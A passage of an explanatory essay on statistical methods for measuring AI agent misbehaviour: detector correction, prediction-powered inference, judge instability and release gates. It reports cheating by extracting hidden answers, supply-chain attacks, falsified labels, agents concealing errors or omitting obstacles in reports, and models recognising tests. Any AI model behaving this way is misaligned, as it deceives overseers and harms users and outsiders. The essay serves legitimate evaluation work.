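    Trials        260 started: 200 eligible, 50 ineligible, 10 errors
    Runs          5 runs of 40 eligible trials
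    Concealments  1, 6, 2, 5, 2
    Rate per run  2.5%, 15%, 5%, 12.5%, 5%
    Agreement     Chi-square 6.4 on 4 degrees of freedom, p = 0.17
    Overall rate  16 of 200, 8.0%
    Interval      5.0% to 12.6% (95%, Wilson, independent trials)
    Applies to    This scenario at these settings

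## Errors of the detector and the behaviour of the model

The rates and intervals so far assume that the detector makes no mistakes. Real detectors miss some concealments and flag some honest updates, so 16 flags in 200 trials may not mean 16 concealments. The detector is also part of the pipeline that evaluators want to cover with assertions. If it is a language model, it can return different verdicts on the same transcript.

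### From flags to concealments

Two numbers describe a detector's accuracy. Its sensitivity is the share of transcripts with a concealment that it flags. Its specificity is the share of transcripts without a concealment that it leaves unflagged. Let p be the true concealment rate and q the share of trials that the detector flags. Some flags come from real concealments and some from honest updates:

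    q = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for p gives the correction:

    p = (q + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If a detector with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity flags 8% of trials, the corrected rate of concealment is 0.03/0.85, or 3.5%. In 200 trials, that means about 7 concealments and 193 disclosures. The detector flags 6.4 of the concealments and 9.6 of the disclosures on average, so about 60% of its 16 flags are false. If the agent concealed the error in 8% of trials, this detector would flag about 24 of the 200.

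The epidemiologists Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to LLM judges, which are language models that grade other models' answers.

### Why specificity matters most when the behaviour is rare

The evaluator has to estimate sensitivity and specificity from transcripts that people have labelled, and small errors in specificity have large effects. With 8% flagged, the corrected rate changes as follows:

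| Sensitivity | Specificity | Corrected rate |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 95% | 4.0% |
| 100% | 95% | 3.2% |
| 90% | 92% | 0% |
| 90% | 98% | 6.8% |

Changing the detector's sensitivity by twenty points changes the answer by less than one point, but changing its specificity by six points moves the answer from zero to 6.8%. Specificity has the larger effect because the detector could wrongly flag any of 193 honest updates but could miss only 7 concealments.

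Lee and colleagues give a formula for the variance of the corrected rate. Here n is the number of new trials, m₀ the number of labelled disclosures and m₁ the number of labelled concealments:

    variance = [ q(1 − q)/n
               + (1 − p)² × specificity × (1 − specificity)/m₀
               + p² × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity)/m₁ ]
               / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)²

The first line is the ordinary sampling error. The other two lines come from the limited number of labels, and p² makes the last one tiny when the behaviour is rare. The divisor increases all three, and the variance is enormous if the detector is little better than guessing.

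| New trials | Labelled disclosures | Labelled concealments | Standard error of the corrected rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 50 | 50 | 4.2 points |
| 200 | 100 | 100 | 3.4 points |
| 200 | 178 | 22 | 2.9 points |
| 2,000 | 100 | 100 | 2.6 points |
| 2,000 | 1,000 | 100 | 1.1 points |

With 100 labels of each kind, running ten times as many trials reduces the standard error only from 3.4 points to 2.6. Lee and colleagues recommend labelling about ten transcripts of each kind first, then using the results to decide how to divide the remaining labels. In this example, their rule gives about eight labelled disclosures for every labelled concealment, as in the third row.

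The full method adjusts slightly for limited data. For 16 flags in 200 trials and 100 labels of each kind, it gives an interval of 0% to 10.2%. A Wilson interval that ignored the detector's errors would run from 5.0% to 12.6%, which excludes the corrected rate of 3.5%.

The same uncertainty affects tests of whether a rate is below a limit. In *Noisy but Valid*, Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026) convert a limit on the true rate into a limit on the flagged rate, then lower it to allow for uncertainty in both the trials and the labels. If the agent may conceal at most 5% of errors, the converted limit is 9.25%. With 200 trials, 100 labelled disclosures and 100 labelled concealments, the allowance lowers it to about 4.5%. Since the detector flags 5% of honest updates, an agent that never concealed anything would fail about two times in three. With 2,000 trials, 1,000 labelled disclosures and the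 same 100 labelled concealments, the limit would be 7.7%, and an honest agent would nearly always pass.

### Prediction-powered inference

If people have to label transcripts anyway, they could count the concealments themselves and ignore the detector. Lee and colleagues examined when this is more precise, using data from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two answers. For all seven judges they tested, human labels alone gave a smaller variance than the judge's corrected verdicts. On another benchmark, AlpacaEval, one judge was accurate enough that its corrected verdicts gave the smaller variance.

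Prediction-powered inference (PPI) combines the two sources. People label a random sample of the trials, and the detector grades all of them. A later version, PPI++, uses the detector's verdicts to adjust the human count:

    rate = people's rate in the sample
           + λ × (flagged rate in the rest − flagged rate in the sample)

Suppose people find 9 concealments in a sample of 200, or 4.5%. The detector flags 10% of that sample but only 8% of the other trials, which suggests that the sample contained unusually many concealments. If λ, the weight given to the detector, is 0.35, PPI++ lowers the estimate by 0.35 × 2 = 0.7 points, to 3.8%. PPI++ chooses λ to minimise the variance of the estimate, so a useless detector gets a weight near zero, whereas the original PPI always sets λ to 1.

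For 2,000 trials, of which people read 200, the standard errors in the running example are roughly:

| Method | Standard error |
|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 1.3 points |
| Correction for sensitivity and specificity | 2.0 points |
| PPI | 1.7 points |
| PPI++ | 1.1 points |

Only PPI++ improves on the human labels, and only slightly. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that with enough data PPI is more precise than the older correction unless the judge is perfect, and that PPI++ does at least as well as PPI.

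They also tested the methods on three pairs of chatbots from Chatbot Arena, with GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as judges. They used 10% of the human votes as labels, hid the rest, and repeated this with 1,000 random splits. For some pairs, the uncorrected interval never contained the true win rate. The PPI++ intervals contained it about as often as they should. At the 90% level, they were 27 to 30 percentage points wide, compared with 76 to 96 points for the older correction. But the ordinary formula would give intervals of about 24 to 26 points from the 41 to 49 human labels alone, so the judges, whose verdicts were too close to guessing, added no precision.

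Lee and colleagues got better results with the older correction. In 10,000 simulations of a judge with 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity, using 1,000 answers and 200 labels, the corrected intervals contained the true accuracy about 95% of the time. The uncorrected intervals almost never did for most levels of accuracy. On Chatbot Arena, their 95% intervals for six older models contained the true win rate 95% to 99% of the time, but were still 18 to 27 percentage points wide.

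### Which labels can be reused

PPI needs a random sample of the trials being measured, so planted transcripts are unsuitable. Suppose an evaluator plants 100 concealments and 100 disclosures, and the detector flags 95 of the 200. With λ at 1, the formula gives 50% + 8% − 47.5%, or 10.5%, although the true rate is 3.5%. The correction for sensitivity and specificity gives the right answer here because it doesn't depend on how common concealments are in the labelled set. Lee and colleagues prefer it for this reason.

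Reading only the flagged transcripts doesn't give a random sample. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) points out that most work applying prediction-powered inference to AI evaluation assumes that earlier results don't influence which cases people label. The paper is among the recent attempts to relax that assumption.

Lee and colleagues' argument depends on the detector being equally accurate on the labelled set and the new trials, but planted transcripts may be easier to judge than real ones. Accuracy can also change with the tested model. If a new version of the agent is just as honest but writes vaguer updates, specificity might fall from 95% to 91%. The detector would then flag 11.9% of trials, and an evaluator who still uses 95% would calculate a concealment rate of 8.1% and conclude that concealment has more than doubled.

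Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found an extreme case of this on biology questions. Gemma 3 12B's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher than Qwen 2.5 7B's, but the corrected estimate using one set of labels for both models put Gemma 33 points behind (95% interval 19 to 49). The judge, Mistral Large, was barely better than guessing on Gemma's answers but clearly better than guessing on Qwen's. PPI++ with separate labels for each model put Gemma ahead, but by 15 points instead of 4.8.

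On mathematics questions, the judge's accuracy did not differ significantly between the two models, yet the shared correction produced a significant difference of 9 points when the true difference was 0.3. An evaluator comparing two versions of an agent should therefore label transcripts from both. Fiedler also recommends reporting sensitivity and specificity for each model, with intervals, and making weaker claims when they are poor.

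### Different verdicts on the same transcript

Sensitivity and specificity describe how often a detector is right on average, but not whether it would give the same verdict again. In *Dissecting Non-Determinism in Large Language Models*, da Silveira, Vega Centeno Olivera and colleagues point out that randomness enters both when a model responds and when a judge evaluates the response.

*Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) measured how much a model judge's verdicts vary when the answers it compares stay the same. Four judges each compared fixed pairs of answers ten times, at temperature 0 and with no change of version. Two verdicts by the same judge on the same pair disagreed 0.13% of the time for Claude Haiku 4.5, the lowest rate, and 9.7% of the time for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on one benchmark, the highest. The rate for Gemini 2.5 Pro was about 5%. Most of its verdicts never changed,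 but on the roughly one in eight comparisons where they did, two verdicts disagreed about 40% of the time.

Other studies found similar instability. *Safer or Luckier?* (2025) reports that, between identical runs at temperature 0, GPT-4 Turbo changed 5.7% of its votes on which answer was safer, while one other judge changed none. *Jagged Judges* (2026) gives a range of 2% to 9% for leading judges. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), Yagubyan asked two small OpenAI models to compare 29 pairs of answers 50 times each at temperature 1. On average, 13.6% of verdicts differed from the majority. It took 11 votes to get the same majority verdict as all 50 with 95% probability. Yagubyan chose answers of similar quality and changed their order at random, so part of this variation comes from the judges' bias towards whichever answer came first.

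None of these figures is the error rate of a detector that looks for concealment, which may be easier or harder to judge. An evaluator can measure the variation directly by storing the 200 transcripts and grading each one five times. The tested model doesn't run again, so any difference between verdicts on one transcript comes from the detector. The results might be:

| Flags in five gradings | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
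|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcripts | 175 | 6 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 10 |

The flagged rate is still 8%, or 80 flags in 1,000 gradings. Two gradings of the same transcript disagree 3.8% of the time on average. Half of that, 0.019, is the variance the detector adds to a single verdict. The total variance of a single verdict is 0.08 × 0.92, or 0.074, so the detector's randomness accounts for about a quarter of that variance. The rest comes from differences between the transcripts.

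Grading each transcript five times reduces the standard error of the flagged rate from 1.9 points to 1.7. Adding 200 trials, each graded once, would reduce it to 1.4. The ordinary interval already includes the detector's randomness if verdicts on different transcripts vary independently, so repeated grading mainly helps the evaluator find the source of the variation. If the provider returned stored answers, the detector would look too consistent, so Ayyagari suggests adding a different meaningless string to each request.

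A majority vote would flag 15 transcripts here. But voting changes the detector's sensitivity and specificity, so the evaluator would have to measure the accuracy of the vote. Repetition also doesn't correct consistent mistakes, so all ten transcripts with five flags could contain honest updates. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) describes a transcript in which an agent correctly refused an illegal request. The judge labelled the transcript unsafe four times in a row, then safe after the researchers moved an irrelevant exception to the start of the safety policy.

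Ayyagari's results also suggest that consistent differences between judges matter more than random ones. With Gemini as the judge, no tested model switched between winning and losing against the baseline across the ten runs. But on one benchmark, Gemini and Sonnet 4.5 ranked about 8 of 45 pairs of models in opposite orders. Some answers were cut off, which may have increased the disagreement.

### Planted transcripts and a random detector

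The rule for assertions was that a check must always pass if the evaluator's code is correct. When the detector is a model, the check on planted transcripts breaks this rule. If the detector gives the right verdict on each of 20 planted transcripts 99% of the time, it will get all 20 right in only 82% of runs. The check is flaky for the same reason as `test_model_does_not_conceal`, except that the random model is now the detector instead of the model being tested.

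Evaluators can keep the rule by separating the detector's code from its judgement. They can save a reply from the detector and assert that the code reads it correctly, then measure how often new replies are right:

```python
def test_reads_detector_reply():
    reply = load("saved_reply_concealed")
    assert read_verdict(reply) == "concealed"

def test_measure_detector():
    right = sum(detector(t) == "concealed"
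                for t in PLANTED_CONCEALMENTS)        # 100 transcripts
    report(right, 100, interval(right, 100))          # no assertion
```

If the detector detects 90 of 100 planted concealments, its sensitivity is 90%, with a Wilson interval of 82.6% to 94.5%. Grading ten transcripts ten times each would be less informative, because repeated verdicts on one transcript tend to agree.

A detector can fail to read a reply correctly. In one of Ayyagari's pilot studies, the code could not extract a verdict from about 24% of Gemini's replies, often because the reply reached its maximum length before giving one. Ayyagari then required replies in a fixed format and stopped the experiment if more than 1% of a run's verdicts were unreadable. In the main study, at least 99.8% of verdicts were valid.

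The evaluator can also choose a different kind of detector or freeze its version, but each choice has a cost:

| Choice | Benefit | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| A detector written in ordinary code | It gives each transcript the same verdict every time, so planted transcripts can remain assertions | It misses wordings that its author didn't foresee |
| A model with a measured accuracy | It can handle unexpected wordings, and the rate can include its errors | People must label transcripts, and a fall in accuracy doesn't automatically fail a test |
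| A pinned version of a model | A new version of the detector can't disturb comparisons over time | Its verdicts can still vary, and the provider may withdraw it |

Ayyagari planned to compare two versions of Gemini Pro, but the provider retired the older one during the study. An open model that runs on the evaluator's own server and gives repeatable outputs avoids both drawbacks in the last row, but it may be less accurate than the best hosted models.

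For the status update, combining code with a model seems best. The code can check whether the correct figure appears, and the model can judge the wording when it doesn't. Assertions then test the code, and the evaluator measures the whole detector's accuracy on labelled transcripts. In a run of only 200 trials, people can also read every transcript, which removes most of the problem of detector errors.

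### When the counting rule outweighs chance

Even when a detector finds every instance of a behaviour, evaluators must still decide how to score it. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon (its headline measure of task length) of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The model often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same scaffold.

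| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, although all three come from the same trials. The interval for the usual rule, 5 to 40 hours, doesn't include either of the other estimates, because it covers only the uncertainty left after METR has chosen a rule. More trials would narrow that interval but wouldn't show which rule is right. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measure of the model's abilities.

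Each scoring rule also measures something different. Counting cheating as failure measures how often the model completes tasks as instructed, which depends on both its ability and its willingness to follow the rules. Counting it as success gives the model credit for finding faults in the test. Discarding the attempts left METR without any data on several of the long tasks that were most informative, so that rule is not neutral. An evaluator can choose one rule before the trials begin, but should also publish the results under the others when they differ this much.

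## Whether a measured rate should block a change or a release

Once an evaluator has reported a concealment rate of 8%, with an interval of 5.0% to 12.6%, someone has to decide whether to release the agent. Some people think the evaluator should report the rate and let people weigh it against everything else they know. Others want a gate, a rule that blocks a change or a release when the interval crosses a limit the team fixed beforehand. Bhardwaj favours gates, and AgentAssay includes them, with each team setting its own tolerance for risk. Evaluators who write assertions only for what they built tend to let pipeline failures block a change and to measure the model's behaviour on a schedule, such as every night.

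Teams have no accepted standard for choosing a limit. According to *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*, developers decide project by project how many failures to accept, without formal criteria.

### Separating the estimate from the decision

Suppose that a company considers any concealment rate above 10% unacceptable, and that its detector makes no mistakes. Before the trials, the evaluator treats all rates from 0% to 100% as equally likely, which statisticians call a uniform prior. After 16 concealments in 200 trials, the probability of each possible rate r is proportional to:

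    r^16 × (1 − r)^184

About 20% of the area under this curve lies above r = 10%, so there is about a 20% chance that the agent's rate exceeds the limit.

The decision also depends on what each mistake would cost. Let P be the probability that the agent exceeds the limit, B the cost of releasing an agent that does, and D the cost of needlessly delaying one that doesn't:

    expected cost of releasing = P × B
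    expected cost of blocking  = (1 − P) × D
    block if B / D > (1 − P) / P = 0.80 / 0.20 = 4

Blocking is therefore right if a bad release would do more than four times as much harm as a needless delay. A team whose colleagues check every update anyway might put the ratio at 1 and release the agent, while a team whose agent reports to a hospital might put it at 100 and block the release, even if both teams agree completely about the evidence.

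| A bad release costs, compared with a needless delay | Block at this many concealments in 200 trials |
|---|---|
| The same | 20 or more |
| 4 times as much | 16 or more |
| 20 times as much | 13 or more |
| 100 times as much | 11 or more |

The number of trials matters too, even if the observed rate stays at 8%:

| Concealments | Probability that the rate exceeds 10% | Block if a bad release costs more than |
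|---|---|---|
| 4 of 50 | 41% | 1.4 times a needless delay |
| 8 of 100 | 31% | 2.2 times |
| 16 of 200 | 20% | 4 times |
| 32 of 400 | 10% | 9 times |
| 80 of 1,000 | 1.7% | 57 times |

A team can also postpone the decision and run more trials. If a needless delay costs $10,000 and a bad release costs four times as much, releasing and blocking both have an expected cost of about $8,000. Another 200 trials would roughly halve that, because the team would often learn which choice is right. Those trials are therefore worth about $4,000, or $20 each.

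The result depends on the calculation's assumptions. With the imperfect detector from the previous section (90% sensitivity and 95% specificity), 16 flags would put the chance that the rate exceeds 10% at about 1% instead of 20%. The calculation also treats rates of 10.1% and 40% as equally bad. If every concealment does the same harm, the team can drop the limit and compare expected harm. The average of the curve above is 8.4%, so with 5,000 updates a month, the new agent would conceal about 220 more errors each month than an old one with a known rate of 4%. The team then has to decide whether the new version's advantages outweigh the harm from those additional concealed errors.

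### The costs hidden in a 95% rule

"Block when the interval crosses the limit" can mean two things. A team might block only if the whole Wilson interval is above 10%, which takes at least 29 concealments in 200 trials. Or it might release only if the whole interval is below 10%, which allows at most 11. An agent with 16 concealments would pass under the first rule and fail under the second.

Each rule implies a judgement about how the harm of a bad release compares with the harm of a needless delay. Blocking at 12 or more makes sense if a bad release does about 32 to 62 times as much harm as a needless delay. Waiting for 29 makes sense only if a needless delay does about 34 to 56 times as much harm as a bad release, which few people would defend for an agent that conceals errors. A team that picks 95% out of habit has chosen one of these ratios, probably without noticing. It is better to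 estimate both harms first and derive the limit from them.

If a company first gives the agent to a tenth of its users and can withdraw it quickly, a bad release does about a tenth of the harm. A cost ratio of 20 then falls to 2, and 16 concealments no longer justify blocking the release.

### What a full check costs

Bhardwaj estimates that a full check of 5,000 trials would cost $25,000 to $75,000, assuming $5 to $15 per trial. That is far more per trial than in Bhardwaj's own experiments, where 7,605 trials cost $227, or about three cents each. Elsewhere, the same report puts a trial at $0.01 to $1.00.

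OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* lists GPT-6.2 Astra at $8 per million input tokens, $0.40 per million for input the server has already stored, and $40 per million output tokens. At these prices, a short status update trial that uses 20,000 new input tokens, 80,000 stored ones and 5,000 output tokens would cost about 39 cents, and the 200 trials would cost about $78.

| Price per trial | One full check before a release | A check on each of 30 nights | A check on each of 400 commits |
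|---|---|---|---|
| $0.03 | $150 | $4,500 | $60,000 |
| $0.39 | $2,000 | $59,000 | $780,000 |
| $5 | $25,000 | $750,000 | $10 million |
| $15 | $75,000 | $2.25 million | $30 million |

A team that makes 400 commits (saved changes to the code) a month makes twenty per working day, and few teams would pay for a full check of each one, even at 39 cents per trial. A check before each release is affordable at most of these prices. Long tasks can cost far more. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports median costs of $429 and $168 per successful run for the two models in a simulated attack on a company network. The UK AI Security Institute ran GPT-6.2 Astra 12 times and it succeeded every time, which is still compatible with a success rate of 78%. At $168 each, 5,000 trials would cost $840,000.

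Tests with a stub cost almost nothing, so they can run on every commit and block it if they fail. The team can also run four trials of each of the 50 scenarios every night, which would cost $1,000 to $3,000 a night even at Bhardwaj's higher prices. Those 200 trials can reveal a large change in the overall rate, but four trials of a scenario can reveal only a collapse in its rate. After 25 nights, the team has 100 trials per scenario, though they come from 25 versions of the agent if the developers changed it every day.

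With a nightly schedule, the team learns of a bad change up to a day late and doesn't know which commit caused it. If there were twenty commits that day, developers can find the bad one by testing the middle one and halving the remaining range each time, which takes at most five comparisons. Each comparison needs enough trials to detect the change.

Teams can also run some scenarios fewer times than others. The UK AI Security Institute offers an open tool, optstop, that keeps running tests where uncertainty is high and stops where estimates are precise or stable enough. Stopping when an estimate is precise is safer than stopping when it looks favourable, but this rule can still bias the result, because a run that happens to contain few concealments also looks precise sooner.

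### Regressions that Claude Code's tests missed

Anthropic recommends a regression suite that an agent should pass nearly 100% of the time. As the agent improves, teams can add tasks that it once struggled with. A drop of a given size also takes fewer trials to detect when the pass rate starts near 100%. Detecting a fall from 99% to 95% takes about 280 trials of each version, while detecting a fall from 52% to 48% takes about 2,450.

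A high pass rate is evidence only about the behaviour the suite tests. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces a month of complaints about the company's coding agent to three changes in March and April 2026.

On March 4, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium because long periods of thinking could make the program appear frozen. In its tests, medium effort slightly lowered intelligence and made waits much shorter, and the company decided the tradeoff was worthwhile. Users disagreed, and Anthropic reversed the change on April 7. Anthropic had measured the decline correctly but misjudged how much users would mind it.

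On March 26, Anthropic released a change meant to clear old reasoning once from sessions that had been idle for over an hour. A bug cleared the reasoning on every later turn, which left Claude without a record of why it was doing things. The change passed code reviews, automated tests and use by the company's own staff. A limit on a measured rate would not have caught the bug, because the tests didn't cover the affected sessions. Since the fault was in ordinary code, a test with a stub model could have caught it by resuming an idle session, taking two turns and asserting that the second request still contained the reasoning from the first.

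On April 16, Anthropic added an instruction to keep answers short. It had tested the change for several weeks and found no regressions. When it later ran a broader set of evaluations, one showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic removed the instruction on April 20. Such a drop is hard to detect. If it was a fall from 80% to 77%, detecting it would take about 2,900 trials of each version. Anthropic could act on modest evidence because removing one instruction has little downside.

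The mistakes lost Anthropic business, with several users saying they had cancelled their subscriptions (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic was also slow to find the faults from complaints, because it could not at first distinguish these from normal variation in feedback. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes the same difficulty with an earlier set of bugs.

Anthropic now runs a broad suite of evaluations for every change to Claude Code's system prompt (its standing instructions). For changes that might reduce intelligence, it promises a waiting period, a broader suite and a gradual release. These measures address the tests' narrow coverage and limit the damage when the tests miss something.

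### Published rates, with and without counts

Safety evaluators now publish many behaviour rates, but not always with the information a reader needs to judge them against a limit. For example, the UK AI Security Institute gave GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, difficult hacking tasks in a simulation. The institute counted how often the model carried out a supply-chain attack, which means slipping malicious code into software that others use. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) gives rates of 29.2% for Astra, 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5, but not the number of runs or uncertainty intervals.

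The missing counts matter because the percentages would fit either 48 or 480 runs of each model. With 48 runs, Astra's interval would be 18% to 43%, and GPT-5.5's clean record would be consistent with a rate of up to 6%. With 480 runs, Astra's interval would be 25% to 33%, and GPT-5.5's upper bound would be 0.6%.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives counts for the institute's test and for one by Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception. It also reports how many serious flags a monitor raised when OpenAI simulated its employees' coding tasks. The intervals below are Wilson intervals calculated from those counts, assuming the trials are independent.

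| Behaviour and model | Count | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supply-chain attack when the instructions didn't mention internet access, Astra | 60 of 499 | 12.0% | 9.5% to 15.2% |
| The same when the instructions more clearly ruled it out, Astra | 2 of 500 | 0.4% | 0.1% to 1.4% |
| Falsified data labels, Astra | 17 of 10,000 | 0.17% | 0.11% to 0.27% |
| Falsified data labels, GPT-5.6 Sol | 36 of 100 | 36% | 27% to 46% |
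| Serious flags in coding tasks, Astra | 34 of 54,218 | 0.063% | 0.045% to 0.088% |
| Serious flags in coding tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol | 73 of 54,218 | 0.135% | 0.107% to 0.169% |

The gap between the 12.0% in the system card and the 29.2% in the press is unlikely to be due to chance alone. The two figures probably come from different conditions or ways of counting, but neither source explains the difference.

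In the system card's simulated workplace tests, 18.8% of GPT-5.6 Sol's trials and 3.4% of Astra's had misaligned outcomes, such as unauthorised purchases or leaked data. These rates are harder to use than the card's other results because OpenAI gives no counts or intervals for them. It lists Astra's rate of destructive actions as 0.0%, but the true rate could be as high as 3% if there were 100 trials, or 0.1% if there were 3,000. OpenAI does publish 95% intervals for its results on a fixed set of prompts designed to get around the model's safeguards.

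A limit also has to specify the test it applies to. GPT-5.6 Sol carried out supply-chain attacks in 6.3% of the institute's runs. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that the same model tried to cheat in 12.6% of runs in the institute's other hacking evaluations. When OpenAI selected especially hard problems and planted a tempting shortcut, the model attacked the shortcut 55.4% of the time. Under a general limit of 10% misbehaviour, this model would pass the first test and fail the other two.

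### Release decisions after bad results

OpenAI released Astra with a system card that reported 60 attacks in 499 runs, a rate of 12%. The institute had switched off the classifiers meant to block such attacks, so OpenAI may not have considered that rate acceptable in use. A release limit should apply to the whole system that users will get, but the rate without the classifiers shows how much depends on the safeguards.

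OpenAI uses fixed thresholds, but crossing one doesn't always stop a release. Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its safety framework, and OpenAI responded with stricter security and monitoring. It also introduced alignment evaluations that can block a model from internal use, but its account of internal deployment doesn't give the rates that would trigger a block.

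Much less is known about GPT-6.1 Astra, whose launch OpenAI suspended. Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* links the suspension to concern that existing safeguards might not be enough for future models, but cites no tests of GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI does not appear to have published any rates, trial counts or limit behind the decision, so outsiders can't tell how much test results influenced it or whether it followed a fixed rule.

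OpenAI released the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, despite a result very close to the status update example. thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes the company's finding that the new models resembled GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but were "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work". OpenAI also found that the models resisted jailbreaks less well, and responded by adjusting when they refuse high-risk requests.

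### Excuses without a limit, tuning with one

The objection to reporting rates without a limit is that a team eager to release can excuse any result. If the agent conceals 16 errors in 200 trials, the team can say that 8% is below 10%. If it conceals 24, the 95% confidence interval runs from 8.2% to 17.2%, so the team can say that the rate isn't significantly above 10%. If it conceals 40, the team can call the scenario unrealistic. Each argument might be sound, but nobody can tell whether the team would have accepted it before seeing the result. If the team writes down a limit in advance, others can at least see when it changes its mind.

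The objection to a limit is that teams will tune the agent to the test. This can happen without dishonesty. Suppose the agent passes with at most 11 concealments in 200 trials, and developers try ten wordings of its instructions, all with a true concealment rate of 8%. Each wording has a 12% chance of passing by luck, so the chance that at least one passes is 71%. The developers will choose a wording that passed and believe they have improved the agent.

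A second check of the chosen wording, with new trials, would again pass only 12% of the time. Using new scenarios as well guards against instructions that work only on the familiar ones. OpenAI took similar precautions with Astra. After training had finished, it built two of its tests of whether the model respects restrictions, so it could not have trained the model on them. OpenAI's *path to astra* describes a perfect score on a hacking benchmark that might have been in the model's training data, and a replacement built from 20 newer vulnerabilities.

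New scenarios don't help if the model recognises that it is in a test. In Apollo's tests, Astra's reasoning mentioned that it might be in a test in 41% to 51% of samples, depending on reasoning effort. Apollo therefore doesn't regard the low rates of misbehaviour as substantial evidence about the model's alignment. A model could pass a release check based on such rates and still behave worse in use, so teams need to keep measuring after release.

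Fresh tests can reduce tuning to the tests, but a report without a limit does nothing to stop people from making excuses. This favours a limit for releases, provided that crossing it stops the release until a named person either orders a fix or records in writing why the release should go ahead. The same limit would work poorly for individual commits, because the trials cost too much and false alarms would be frequent. For behaviours as serious as attacks on outsiders, one confirmed case should stop the release until somebody has investigated it, even if the measured rate is below the limit.
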